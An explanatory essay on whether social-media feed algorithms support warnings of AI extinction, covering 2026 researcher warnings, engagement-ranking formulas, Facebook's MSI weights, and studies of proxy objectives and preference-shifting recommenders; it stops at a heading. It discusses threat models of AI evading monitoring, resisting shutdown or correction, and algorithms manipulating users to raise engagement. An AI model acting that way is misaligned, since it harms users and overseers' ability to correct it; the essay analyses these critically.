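# Does the record of social-media algorithms justify warnings of AI-driven extinction?

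## The extinction warnings and the comparison with social media

Some people who build and study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could kill every human being. One common argument for taking the warning seriously starts with the much simpler software that picks the posts and videos people see on social media. Proponents argue that companies gave this software a badly chosen goal, that it did widespread harm, and that nobody corrected it in time. They conclude that a far more capable system with an equally poor goal could do far worse.

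The argument involves several kinds of software that differ considerably in what they can do. On a platform such as YouTube or Facebook, a recommendation algorithm chooses and orders the items each user sees, which make up the user's feed. It estimates how the user will respond to each candidate item and usually puts those most likely to raise engagement at the top. Engagement is the measured activity of users (clicks, comments, shares and watch time). Such an algorithm does not write anything and cannot act outside the platform.

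A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces new text. Its developers first run huge amounts of text and code through it until it predicts well what comes next, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is an AI system, now usually built around a language model, that takes many steps with software tools to complete a task. It may browse the internet, write and run code, and operate other programs with little supervision. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* notes that this gives an agent many more opportunities to behave in ways its makers did not foresee than a program that only answers questions has.

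### The warnings from 2023 to November 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI runs, and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and does not explain how it would happen, which is partly why so many people with different views could sign it.

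The warnings of autumn 2026 were more specific. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. "Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds another. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, the line that spread most widely was Coxon's claim that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

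Coxon's charge was narrower than many retellings of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the hazards clearly carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but feared that racing would lead it to cut corners later. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he also rejects the label of whistleblower, saying that he gave away no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. His post therefore combines testimony about colleagues' fears with a prediction about competition. His finances give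 little reason to doubt its sincerity. He told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. Hubinger added, in words Stanciuc quotes, that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

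Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that the figure is Hubinger's personal view and that Anthropic has not officially adopted it. Hubinger knows the systems closely, but there are no past cases against which to check his judgement. His forecast also extends to 2036, several years beyond the date in Coxon's post, so the two men made different forecasts even though one endorsed the other. Both warnings concern future systems. Hubinger said that current models pose no extinction threat, and Coxon likewise told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because existing systems could at worst break into computers and damage infrastructure.

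Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote on X on 22 November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the choices of the next year would strongly affect the future. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He told readers to refuse a "handover" of society to AI.

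Wang based part of his argument on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had announced the day before. Wang argued that AI research demands much less intellect than that problem, so models will be clever enough to automate AI research and become superhuman at improving themselves. On 23 November, Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, described the proof as still under mathematical scrutiny, while ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treated the problem as solved. Even a correct proof would not fully support Wang's conclusion, because he said models still lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and those may take longer to supply than he expects.

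Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and shortly before Wang's post he said that the United States Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports both remarks, along with a March Against AI Extinction that took place in London on 21 November. The site also reports a complaint from Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, that Wang never wrote that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so.

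### Extinction, disempowerment and lesser catastrophe

These statements concern different outcomes. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. A lesser catastrophe, such as a crippling attack on power grids or an engineered epidemic, might kill large numbers of people but leave survivors able to govern themselves and rebuild.

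Speakers move from one warning to another, often within days. Coxon's resignation post was about everyone dying. In later interviews, collected by International Business Times Australia, he said that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", and elsewhere that failed alignment could bring "a catastrophic outcome in the next few years". Wang wrote about control and agency, while the politicians who took up his post called for a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams set Hinton's odds of human extinction beside a remark by Senator Bernie Sanders about AI escaping human control. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, responded to the march against extinction with a list that included cyberattacks on infrastructure, bioterrorism and loss of control to rogue AI.

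The slide matters because a probability estimate or piece of evidence for one outcome does not carry over to the next. The chance that AI takes control from humanity cannot be smaller than the chance that it takes control and then kills everyone, and it may be much larger. Someone can therefore accept a warning like Wang's without accepting any claim about extinction. Expert assessments also address different outcomes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, treats loss of control as a possible risk if future systems become able to evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown. It finds that current systems lack these abilities at the level such an outcome would require, and that experts disagree about how likely it is.

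### How Harris, Raskin and Harari make the comparison

Coxon, Hubinger and Wang based their arguments on the pace of AI progress, the race between companies and the lack of a method for aligning superintelligence. The comparison with social media comes mainly from Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Yuval Noah Harari. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for its campaign against addictive design, and Harris appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a widely seen documentary about social media. Harari is a historian who wrote *Sapiens*.

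In an interview with the writer Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris described how he came to the subject. At a conference in about 2015, the attention others gave to future AI frustrated him because he thought social media was already a runaway AI, "maximizing for a narrow goal at the expense of the whole". He now says he was wrong to dismiss the worry about future AI. In January 2023, acquaintances inside AI companies called to tell him that a large jump in capability was coming and that the race between the companies was out of control. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned the results into a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco.

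The talk presented social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, in which the goal of maximising engagement looked harmless but had large unintended consequences. It presented language models as the second contact, which Carrigan, in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, summarises as a shift from machines curating what people have made to machines creating material themselves. Harris, Raskin and Harari put the same idea to a wider public in a March 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, writing that humanity had lost its first contact with AI.

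In the April 2026 interview with Sam Harris, Tristan Harris called the recommendation algorithm a "baby AI". He said it had produced the most anxious and depressed generation in living memory, broken down a shared sense of reality and pushed political parties further apart. He argued mainly that people can predict outcomes from incentives. Anyone who knew that platforms competed for attention could have foreseen shorter attention spans and more outrageous content, he said, and anyone who looks at the race between AI companies can foresee where it leads. He said that everything he and his colleagues had predicted had come true, then softened this to having got the direction right. He offered no test to separate what feeds caused from what happened while they were spreading, so the predictions cannot count for as much as he wants them to.

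Harari makes the fullest version of the comparison in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. He argues that a computer, unlike a printing press, can make decisions and produce ideas by itself. His main example is Facebook in Myanmar. On his account, algorithms instructed to raise engagement found by trial and error that outrage did so, and spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before and during the violence of 2016 and 2017. He considers this an early case of misalignment and connects it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Harari also argues that societies last when they have what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, institutions such as courts, a free press and scientific journals that find and repair errors, and he fears that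 AI will move too fast for these institutions to keep up.

### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, and with the rhetoric removed, the case runs as follows.

1. Social-media companies built feeds to raise engagement, a proxy objective: a measurable quantity that stands in for what the makers or users of a system really want.
2. The pursuit of that objective did serious harm to users and to societies.
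3. Companies and governments failed to correct the harm in time, although signs of it were visible.
4. Newer AI systems have the same faults and much greater capability.
5. So newer AI could do far more harm than feeds did, up to and including human extinction.

The first four premises are factual claims, and people dispute all of them to some degree. Some advocates also want a stronger first premise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, holds that feeds changed their users' preferences as well as serving them.

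The argument's final step assumes that harm grows with capability and that correction does not improve at the same pace. It also moves from harms that people survived to one that nobody would, and the history of social-media feeds contains no example of how that would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known defenders of the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, propose a mechanism based on theory. In the 2026 interview, Harris's example of AI ending humanity was an engineered pathogen. That danger is real enough to discuss, but it does not depend on anything that recommendation algorithms did.

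The premises also contain two different lessons. The technical lesson is that it is hard to specify a goal in measurable terms, and a system that is good at raising a number may raise it in ways its makers never wanted. The institutional lesson is that companies and governments react late, especially when competition is strong or profits are high. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence relates to the technical lesson, and Coxon's account of the race relates to the institutional one.

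The record of social-media feeds may support the institutional lesson without supporting the technical one. If a platform wanted people to spend more time on it, and its algorithm kept them there, then the software worked as its owner intended and the conflict was between the company and its users. Harris leans towards this reading when he explains the outcome by incentives, and away from it when he describes social media as an AI that "went rogue". If the conflict was between company and users, the record cannot show that firms would knowingly accept extinction for gain, because a company can profit for years from a feed that makes its users miserable, but no company would profit from the death of its customers. The comparison could still apply to the race, in which each developer judges that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone more reckless. Carrigan, a sociologist, finds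 it striking that Harris and Raskin could discuss the race at length without discussing the political economy of the technology sector.

Harris describes two ways in which societies come to control a technology. Either a disaster like Chernobyl forces them to clamp down, or they see the danger early and build guardrails first. Societies were late to correct social-media feeds, but people were still alive to study the damage, pass laws and sue. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so if the record does show that institutions react too slowly, that lesson matters most when the first serious mistake could kill everyone.

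Some critics deny that AI has, or will soon have, the broad ability needed to threaten the whole species. Others argue that the danger lies in the conduct of people and companies, who set AI's goals, grant it access and can withdraw both. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a University of New Hampshire physicist quoted by Common Dreams, made both arguments. She wrote that no superintelligence is coming and that "the risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists."

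## How engagement ranking works and where it goes wrong

Each time someone opens a ranked feed, software gathers posts it could show, predicts what the user would do with each one, combines those predictions into a score, and sorts the posts by score. The claim that companies gave their feeds a bad goal is about the scoring step. A poorly chosen scoring formula may put the wrong post on top even if the predictions are accurate and the sorting is correct.

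### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

The candidates are mainly recent posts from the user's friends, groups and followed accounts. Many platforms also add strangers' posts that similar users have liked. There are usually far more candidates than anyone would read.

For each candidate post, a statistical model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. Twitter's algorithm of April 2023 predicted ten, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Facebook has said that its software can use more than 10,000 "signals" for such predictions. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a *Washington Post* report on leaked documents,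 found that the software even took into account whether a video was live and how strong the user's internet connection was.

The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum includes all the predicted actions. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights, which express how much the company values, say, a comment compared with a click.

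Suppose a click has a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 5. Post A is a friend's account of recovering from an operation. Post B is a stranger's sneer at people from the user's home town. The user has a 10 percent chance of clicking on A, a 2 percent chance of commenting and a 1 percent chance of sharing it. For B, the chances are 8, 6 and 3 percent.

Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.35

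Post B: (1 × 0.08) + (10 × 0.06) + (5 × 0.03) = 0.83

The system ranks B first, although the user is more likely to click on A and would say that A was worth more. Better predictions would not change the order, because the example assumes the predictions are already correct. Small changes to the weights would not change it either. Even if shares had no weight, a comment's weight would have to fall below 0.5, half that of a click, before A ranked first.

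The sum has no term for the user's opinion of the post. Suppose the platform also predicted a 60 percent chance that the user would call A worth seeing, and a 20 percent chance for B. Any weight above 1.2 on that prediction would put A first. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms seldom have much data on users' opinions. Platforms record every click, but few users fill in surveys or press a "do not recommend" button.

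### The weights in Facebook's 2018 formula

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would organise its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal documents, describes the point system behind the change. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a "significant" comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

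Other reports on the leaked documents give slightly different figures. KEYT, a Californian television station, carried an article that quotes an internal note on the weights for the first half of 2018. Its figures for likes, reactions and plain reshares match the *Journal*'s, but it puts an RSVP to an event at 15 rather than 30. CBS News also has 15 for an RSVP, so that figure is more likely to be right. According to the note, a comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words), and interactions between people who merely belonged to the same group earned half the points. CBS gives 15 for comments too, which probably refers to those too short to count as significant. Merrill and Oremus report that a comment of a single full stop was once worth 15 likes.

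Facebook judged the change by a metric made up of these points, and organised the feed to raise it. The reports do not show that the ranking score used exactly the same numbers. The scale was also based partly on estimates of how many more posts people would write after receiving likes, comments and reactions. Those estimates do not measure how much a reader gains by seeing a post.

Facebook's ranking formula gave a furious comment as much weight as a grateful one. In 2018 the publisher BuzzFeed posted "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Hagey and Horwitz write that many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that the formula rewarded such material. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged users to press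 the angry emoji to show that they disliked something, although doing so would lead Facebook to show them more posts like it.

Facebook counted each reaction emoji as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The software could also demote a post that looked harmful by halving its score, but in 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, which was enough to put a post at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

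### Why clicks and wishes diverge

Engagement ranking could go wrong even without a conflict between a profit-seeking company and its users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do.

Their everyday comparison is a party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps without meaning to. A kind host refills the bowl, and the guest, who was hoping someone would take it away, eats those too. Refilling it would have been right if the bowl had held salad, but the host can't tell from an empty bowl whether the guest wants more.

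The model splits a user into two selves. The impulsive self, which they call system 1, moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self, system 2, decides whether to open the app at all and gets a say in leaving only when an item fails to tempt system 1. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
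- *W* is what the user could gain by spending that time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, a property that the authors call moreishness.

A session then has two phases. In the first the reflective self is getting something out of it, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second it has had enough but cannot leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Those extra items bring no benefit and cost *W* each. Hence:

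expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero. Moreishness raises the first expression and lowers the second. The table uses invented values of *v̄* = 1.5 and *W* = 1 to show how large these effects can be.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
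|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.833 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures session length can't distinguish the second row from the third, yet the user is much better off in one than in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish because session length keeps rising, it reaches the last row, where the user gains nothing from the visit. If it goes any further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. When moreish content is also more enjoyable, benefit rises with engagement at first and then falls, and maximising engagement still reduces it to zero.

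This is a serious problem for the experiments companies use to judge their feeds. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) quotes a May 2018 Facebook presentation in which an employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably", because so many experiments had shown its value. If those experiments measured value by engagement, they could not have settled the question.

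The model thus gives the technical lesson some independent support, since a well-meaning company could make the same mistake as a greedy one. But it depends on treating the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, and some people would object to that. It also assumes that users can judge roughly what a visit is worth to them and will stay away when it is worth nothing. Users in the model may therefore waste their evenings, but on average they do not end up worse off than if they had never opened the app. The model leaves out addiction, which changes how a person feels without the substance as well as with it, and so could do more harm than the model allows. It also leaves out harm to people who never use the platform.

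### When a goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) asks more generally when pursuing an incomplete goal does damage. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its score. Because resources are limited, beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

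"Consequences of Misaligned AI" models a recommendation algorithm whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares is capped at 100 to represent limited attention and screen space. Because well-being is very hard to measure, the designers ask the algorithm to raise only revenue and engagement quality. Starting from a chronological or random feed, total value rises for a time, levels off and then falls as the algorithm reduces content diversity and community well-being to make room for more revenue and engagement quality.

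How far the total falls depends on how low the neglected attributes can go. If none of the four can drop below zero, the best arrangement gives each of them 5, for a total of 20. An algorithm that maximises only the first two raises each of those to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. The designers lose nearly a third of the possible total, which is bad but hardly catastrophic.

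The main theorem concerns cases without such a floor. It states that a machine pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal will eventually push total value below whatever level one cares to name. The proof needs several assumptions:

- More of any attribute is better for the person, and also uses up more of the limited resources.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This will usually be so if each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit or costs more than the last.
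- At least one attribute missing from the goal can fall very low.
- The machine pushes its score as high as the constraints allow.
- Nobody changes the goal or switches the machine off.

Real feeds meet some of these assumptions. Engagement leaves out much that users and societies care about, and posts compete for limited space. Diminishing returns are also plausible, since the tenth political argument someone sees in an evening is probably worth less than the first.

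The last two assumptions fit feeds badly. A feed only chooses among posts that people have written, although publishers who learn what the formula rewards will supply more of it. Companies also change the goal. Gizmodo's directory of the leaked Facebook documents includes notes on planned changes to the MSI metric in 2020, including one on whether comments made with stickers should count for less. Unhappy users can leave the platform, which limits how far some of the neglected attributes can fall, but a society that the platform has made more hostile cannot escape that way. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to expect a feed to get worse if its owners set a goal and never revise it, but it does not show that any actual feed was heading for unlimited harm.

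Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that correction can work. The person picks the attributes that matter most at the moment, lets the machine improve them for a while, and then picks again. Each round leaves the person better off if three conditions hold. The machine must not destroy value for no gain, it must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not obstruct their attempts to change its goal. Without the first condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. Another remedy is to stop the machine from affecting anything its goal does not mention, though it is hard to see how anyone could list all those things. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper on badly specified goals, groups the result with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises.

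Facebook's ranking software did not prevent engineers from editing the weights. When corrections came late, the people who had to approve them caused the delay. Feeds therefore offer no example of a system that resists correction, which is what worries people most about advanced AI.

### Twitter's feed and its users' own ratings

The theory predicts a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. Milli and colleagues looked for it on Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. They had 806 users in the United States install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance,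 so they had little room to pick flattering results afterwards.

Tweets chosen by the algorithm were more partisan than those in the chronological feed and expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, both by 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary, and social scientists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) The gap was widest for anger, at 0.75 standard deviations among political tweets. People also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

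Readers of the ranked feed reported more of every emotion the survey asked about: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms tune their algorithms to bring users back.

When asked whether they wanted to see the tweets, users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, but rated its tweets overall slightly higher, by 0.06. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. So engagement and stated preference do differ for political tweets, but the audit does not support the broader complaint that ranked feeds mostly show people things they do not want.

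Milli and colleagues then tested an obvious remedy by taking the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated and building a new feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets that attacked the other side were about as common as before. The new feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

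Even on reflection, people seem to want to hear their opponents criticised. Stated preference is also a proxy, and a platform that followed it faithfully could serve each user better while leaving the country just as divided. Ranking by stated preference might work better with a larger pool of tweets, since the algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in this pool for engagement. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not show readers more of their own side.

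The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general, and each audit captured a single moment. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Over the years, the algorithm had influenced which accounts people followed and what those accounts posted, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's effect.

### Rankings that feed on their own results

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to study what happens when clicks determine later rankings, which a snapshot cannot show. Their ranking is much simpler than Facebook's. It moves popular articles up the list without predicting anything about individuals.

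In a first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 Americans each saw lists of ten articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Each list covered one event and drew on outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it. They favoured articles from their own side and articles near the top. Moving up one place raised an article's chance of a click by about 9 percent, so an article at the top was slightly more than twice as likely to be clicked as the same article at the bottom. About half of those with strongly left-wing or right-wing views said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 percent of moderates and centrists.

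These habits form a feedback loop. People with strong views react more often, so a ranking that rewards reactions raises the articles they choose. People with weaker views then find those articles near the top and click on them more, which raises the articles further.

A second experiment, with 1,534 people, let the rankings change as participants used them. One version had a single list for everyone and counted only clicks. The other kept separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning users, and gave an article one point for a click and 101 for a click followed by a like or share. Under the second version, left-leaning and right-leaning users clicked about 20 percent more on the most extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 percent less on centrist ones, while centrist users hardly changed their behaviour. Strongly right-wing articles had an average position of 3.2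 on the right-leaning users' list, compared with 7.7 on the shared list.

The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The reward for a reaction was far larger than the 30 points that Facebook gave a significant comment, and D'Ignazi and colleagues ran only three independent rankings for each topic and version. The increase in extreme clicks was not statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right did not widen for gender policies. The experiment also rewarded reactions and split users into separate lists at the same time, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from each change. In the researchers' simulations, which tested the changes separately, both mattered, but splitting users generally mattered more. All of these results concern clicks, and someone can read a more extreme article without coming to agree with it.

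## Whether feeds change what their users want and believe

Stuart Russell thinks that feeds change their users, a more serious charge than that they cater to people's worse impulses. In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on the control of AI, he argues that an algorithm built to maximise clicks would do more than show users what they like. "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," he writes, as quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*. Russell believes that people with extreme political views are easier to predict than moderates, so the algorithm learns to make people extreme. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he gave the example of YouTube, whose algorithm had reportedly nudged viewers towards extreme views because that made them easier to keep.

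If Russell is right, feeds are an early case of software that changed people to raise its score, without being programmed to change them. That would support the argument about extinction far more than if feeds only showed angry posts to people who already click on them.

Russell's claim about predictability is open to doubt. He concedes that die-hard centrists may have some favourite kind of article, though he finds it hard to imagine what it would be. But people also click on things unrelated to politics. A devoted gardener is highly predictable too, and an algorithm might get more clicks by encouraging that interest than by changing the user's politics.

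### When an algorithm gains by changing its users

Whether a feed has any reason to change people depends on how far ahead its objective looks. Let *r*ₜ be the number of clicks a user gives in round *t*. The user also has a state, made up of tastes, beliefs and habits, which may shift a little in response to each post. An algorithm with a short-sighted, or myopic, objective picks whatever post will raise *r*ₜ in the current round. An algorithm with a long-run objective instead maximises

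Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ

where the sum runs over all future rounds and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later click counts compared with one now. If γ is 0, only the next click counts, and the algorithm gains nothing by changing the user, because any benefit would come later.

Suppose that balanced posts get an average of 0.5 clicks in every round. The user dislikes extreme posts at first, so they get only 0.4, but after three rounds the user has come to like them and they get 0.7.

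| Posts shown | Clicks per round, rounds 1–3 | Clicks per round, rounds 4–10 | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Extreme | 0.4 | 0.7 | 6.1 |

The myopic algorithm compares 0.5 with 0.4, shows a balanced post, and does the same in every later round. If later clicks count in full, the long-run algorithm shows the extreme posts despite a loss in the first three rounds, and is ahead by the fifth. It would still choose them at any γ above about 0.71.

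The incentive also depends on how users behave. If extreme posts drove one user in five off the platform at the start, the average total would fall to 4.9 clicks, and balanced posts would get more. The algorithm also has to try extreme posts on enough people, for long enough, to detect the later gain in clicks.

A myopic algorithm can still change people by accident. If extreme posts earned 0.55 clicks from the start, it would show them in the first round because they were popular, and the user would acquire the same taste for them. So evidence that a feed made its users more extreme would not show that the algorithm had an incentive to do so. Better evidence of such an incentive would be a system that gave up clicks at first and recovered them later from the users it had changed.

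The click rate also doesn't show what happened in the user's mind. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the user might now want more posts of this kind (a change of preference) or believe the claims in them (a change of opinion). Or the user may have had the taste all along and only now found out that such posts exist. Russell's claim is about changes of preference, but experiments on real feeds have mostly measured opinions and feelings.

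### Simulated users

Keeping an algorithm short-sighted takes more than setting γ to zero. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a game in which a learning program plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program trained only on its current reward should defect, and the standard programs did.

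The researchers then added a second layer of training. It ran many copies of the program side by side, regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, and randomly changed their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. The reward had not changed, but the second layer favoured programs that were doing well, and those tended to be the ones that had given up points earlier. A company that tests several versions of its feed for months and keeps the one that retains the most users might create a similar pressure, though Krueger and colleagues did not study that.

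Even without the second layer, one common learning method cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperative moves came right after another cooperative move, and it credited the later move with the reward the earlier one had earned.

They also built a toy news feed. In it, seeing an article always made users more interested in its topic, and users came back less often if the top article did not interest them. The second layer of training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user remained. A feed can therefore make its audience more predictable by driving away users who are hard to predict, without changing anybody's mind. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the possibility of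 such shifts into the simulation. They found that the extra training made the shifts larger, but only in programs that already predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly.

Russell worked on a later simulation study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. The simulated users drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, and in some parts of the circle they chose less randomly, which made them easier to please. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, to train one recommendation algorithm to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement. They trained a third to maximise total engagement too, but penalised it for shifting users'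 tastes too far from where they would otherwise have been.

| Algorithm | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes | Value by tastes formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Total engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Total engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The algorithm that looked ahead got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but judged by users' original tastes, the content they were now consuming had slightly negative value. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The myopic algorithm shifted users' tastes in the same direction by a smaller amount, so being myopic did not guarantee safety.

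The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism can work, but not how common it is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions that would reward manipulating users. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted preference change happens in practice.

### The missing evidence from real feeds

The theory may be correct and still not describe any feed of the 2010s. Changing someone's politics is slow and uncertain, whereas a better guess at what they already like increases clicks immediately. The gain in clicks from shifting a user's tastes might be too small and too delayed for an algorithm to detect among all the other reasons people click.

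The known ranking formulas also seem mostly to ignore later effects, since they have no term for how a post would change the user's tastes. Facebook did estimate one later effect, how much more people would write after receiving comments, but this concerned their activity rather than their opinions.

Carroll and colleagues cite published work by YouTube and Meta on reinforcement learning for recommendations, which had significantly improved performance. Some companies were therefore training systems to optimize for more than the next click. That makes Russell's mechanism possible in real feeds, but it does not show that those systems ever learned to change what people wanted. Russell wrote in 2019 as if this had already happened, with little direct evidence.

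The field experiments that followed tested the more basic question of whether a different feed changes people at all, not whether an algorithm gives up clicks now to get more later.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

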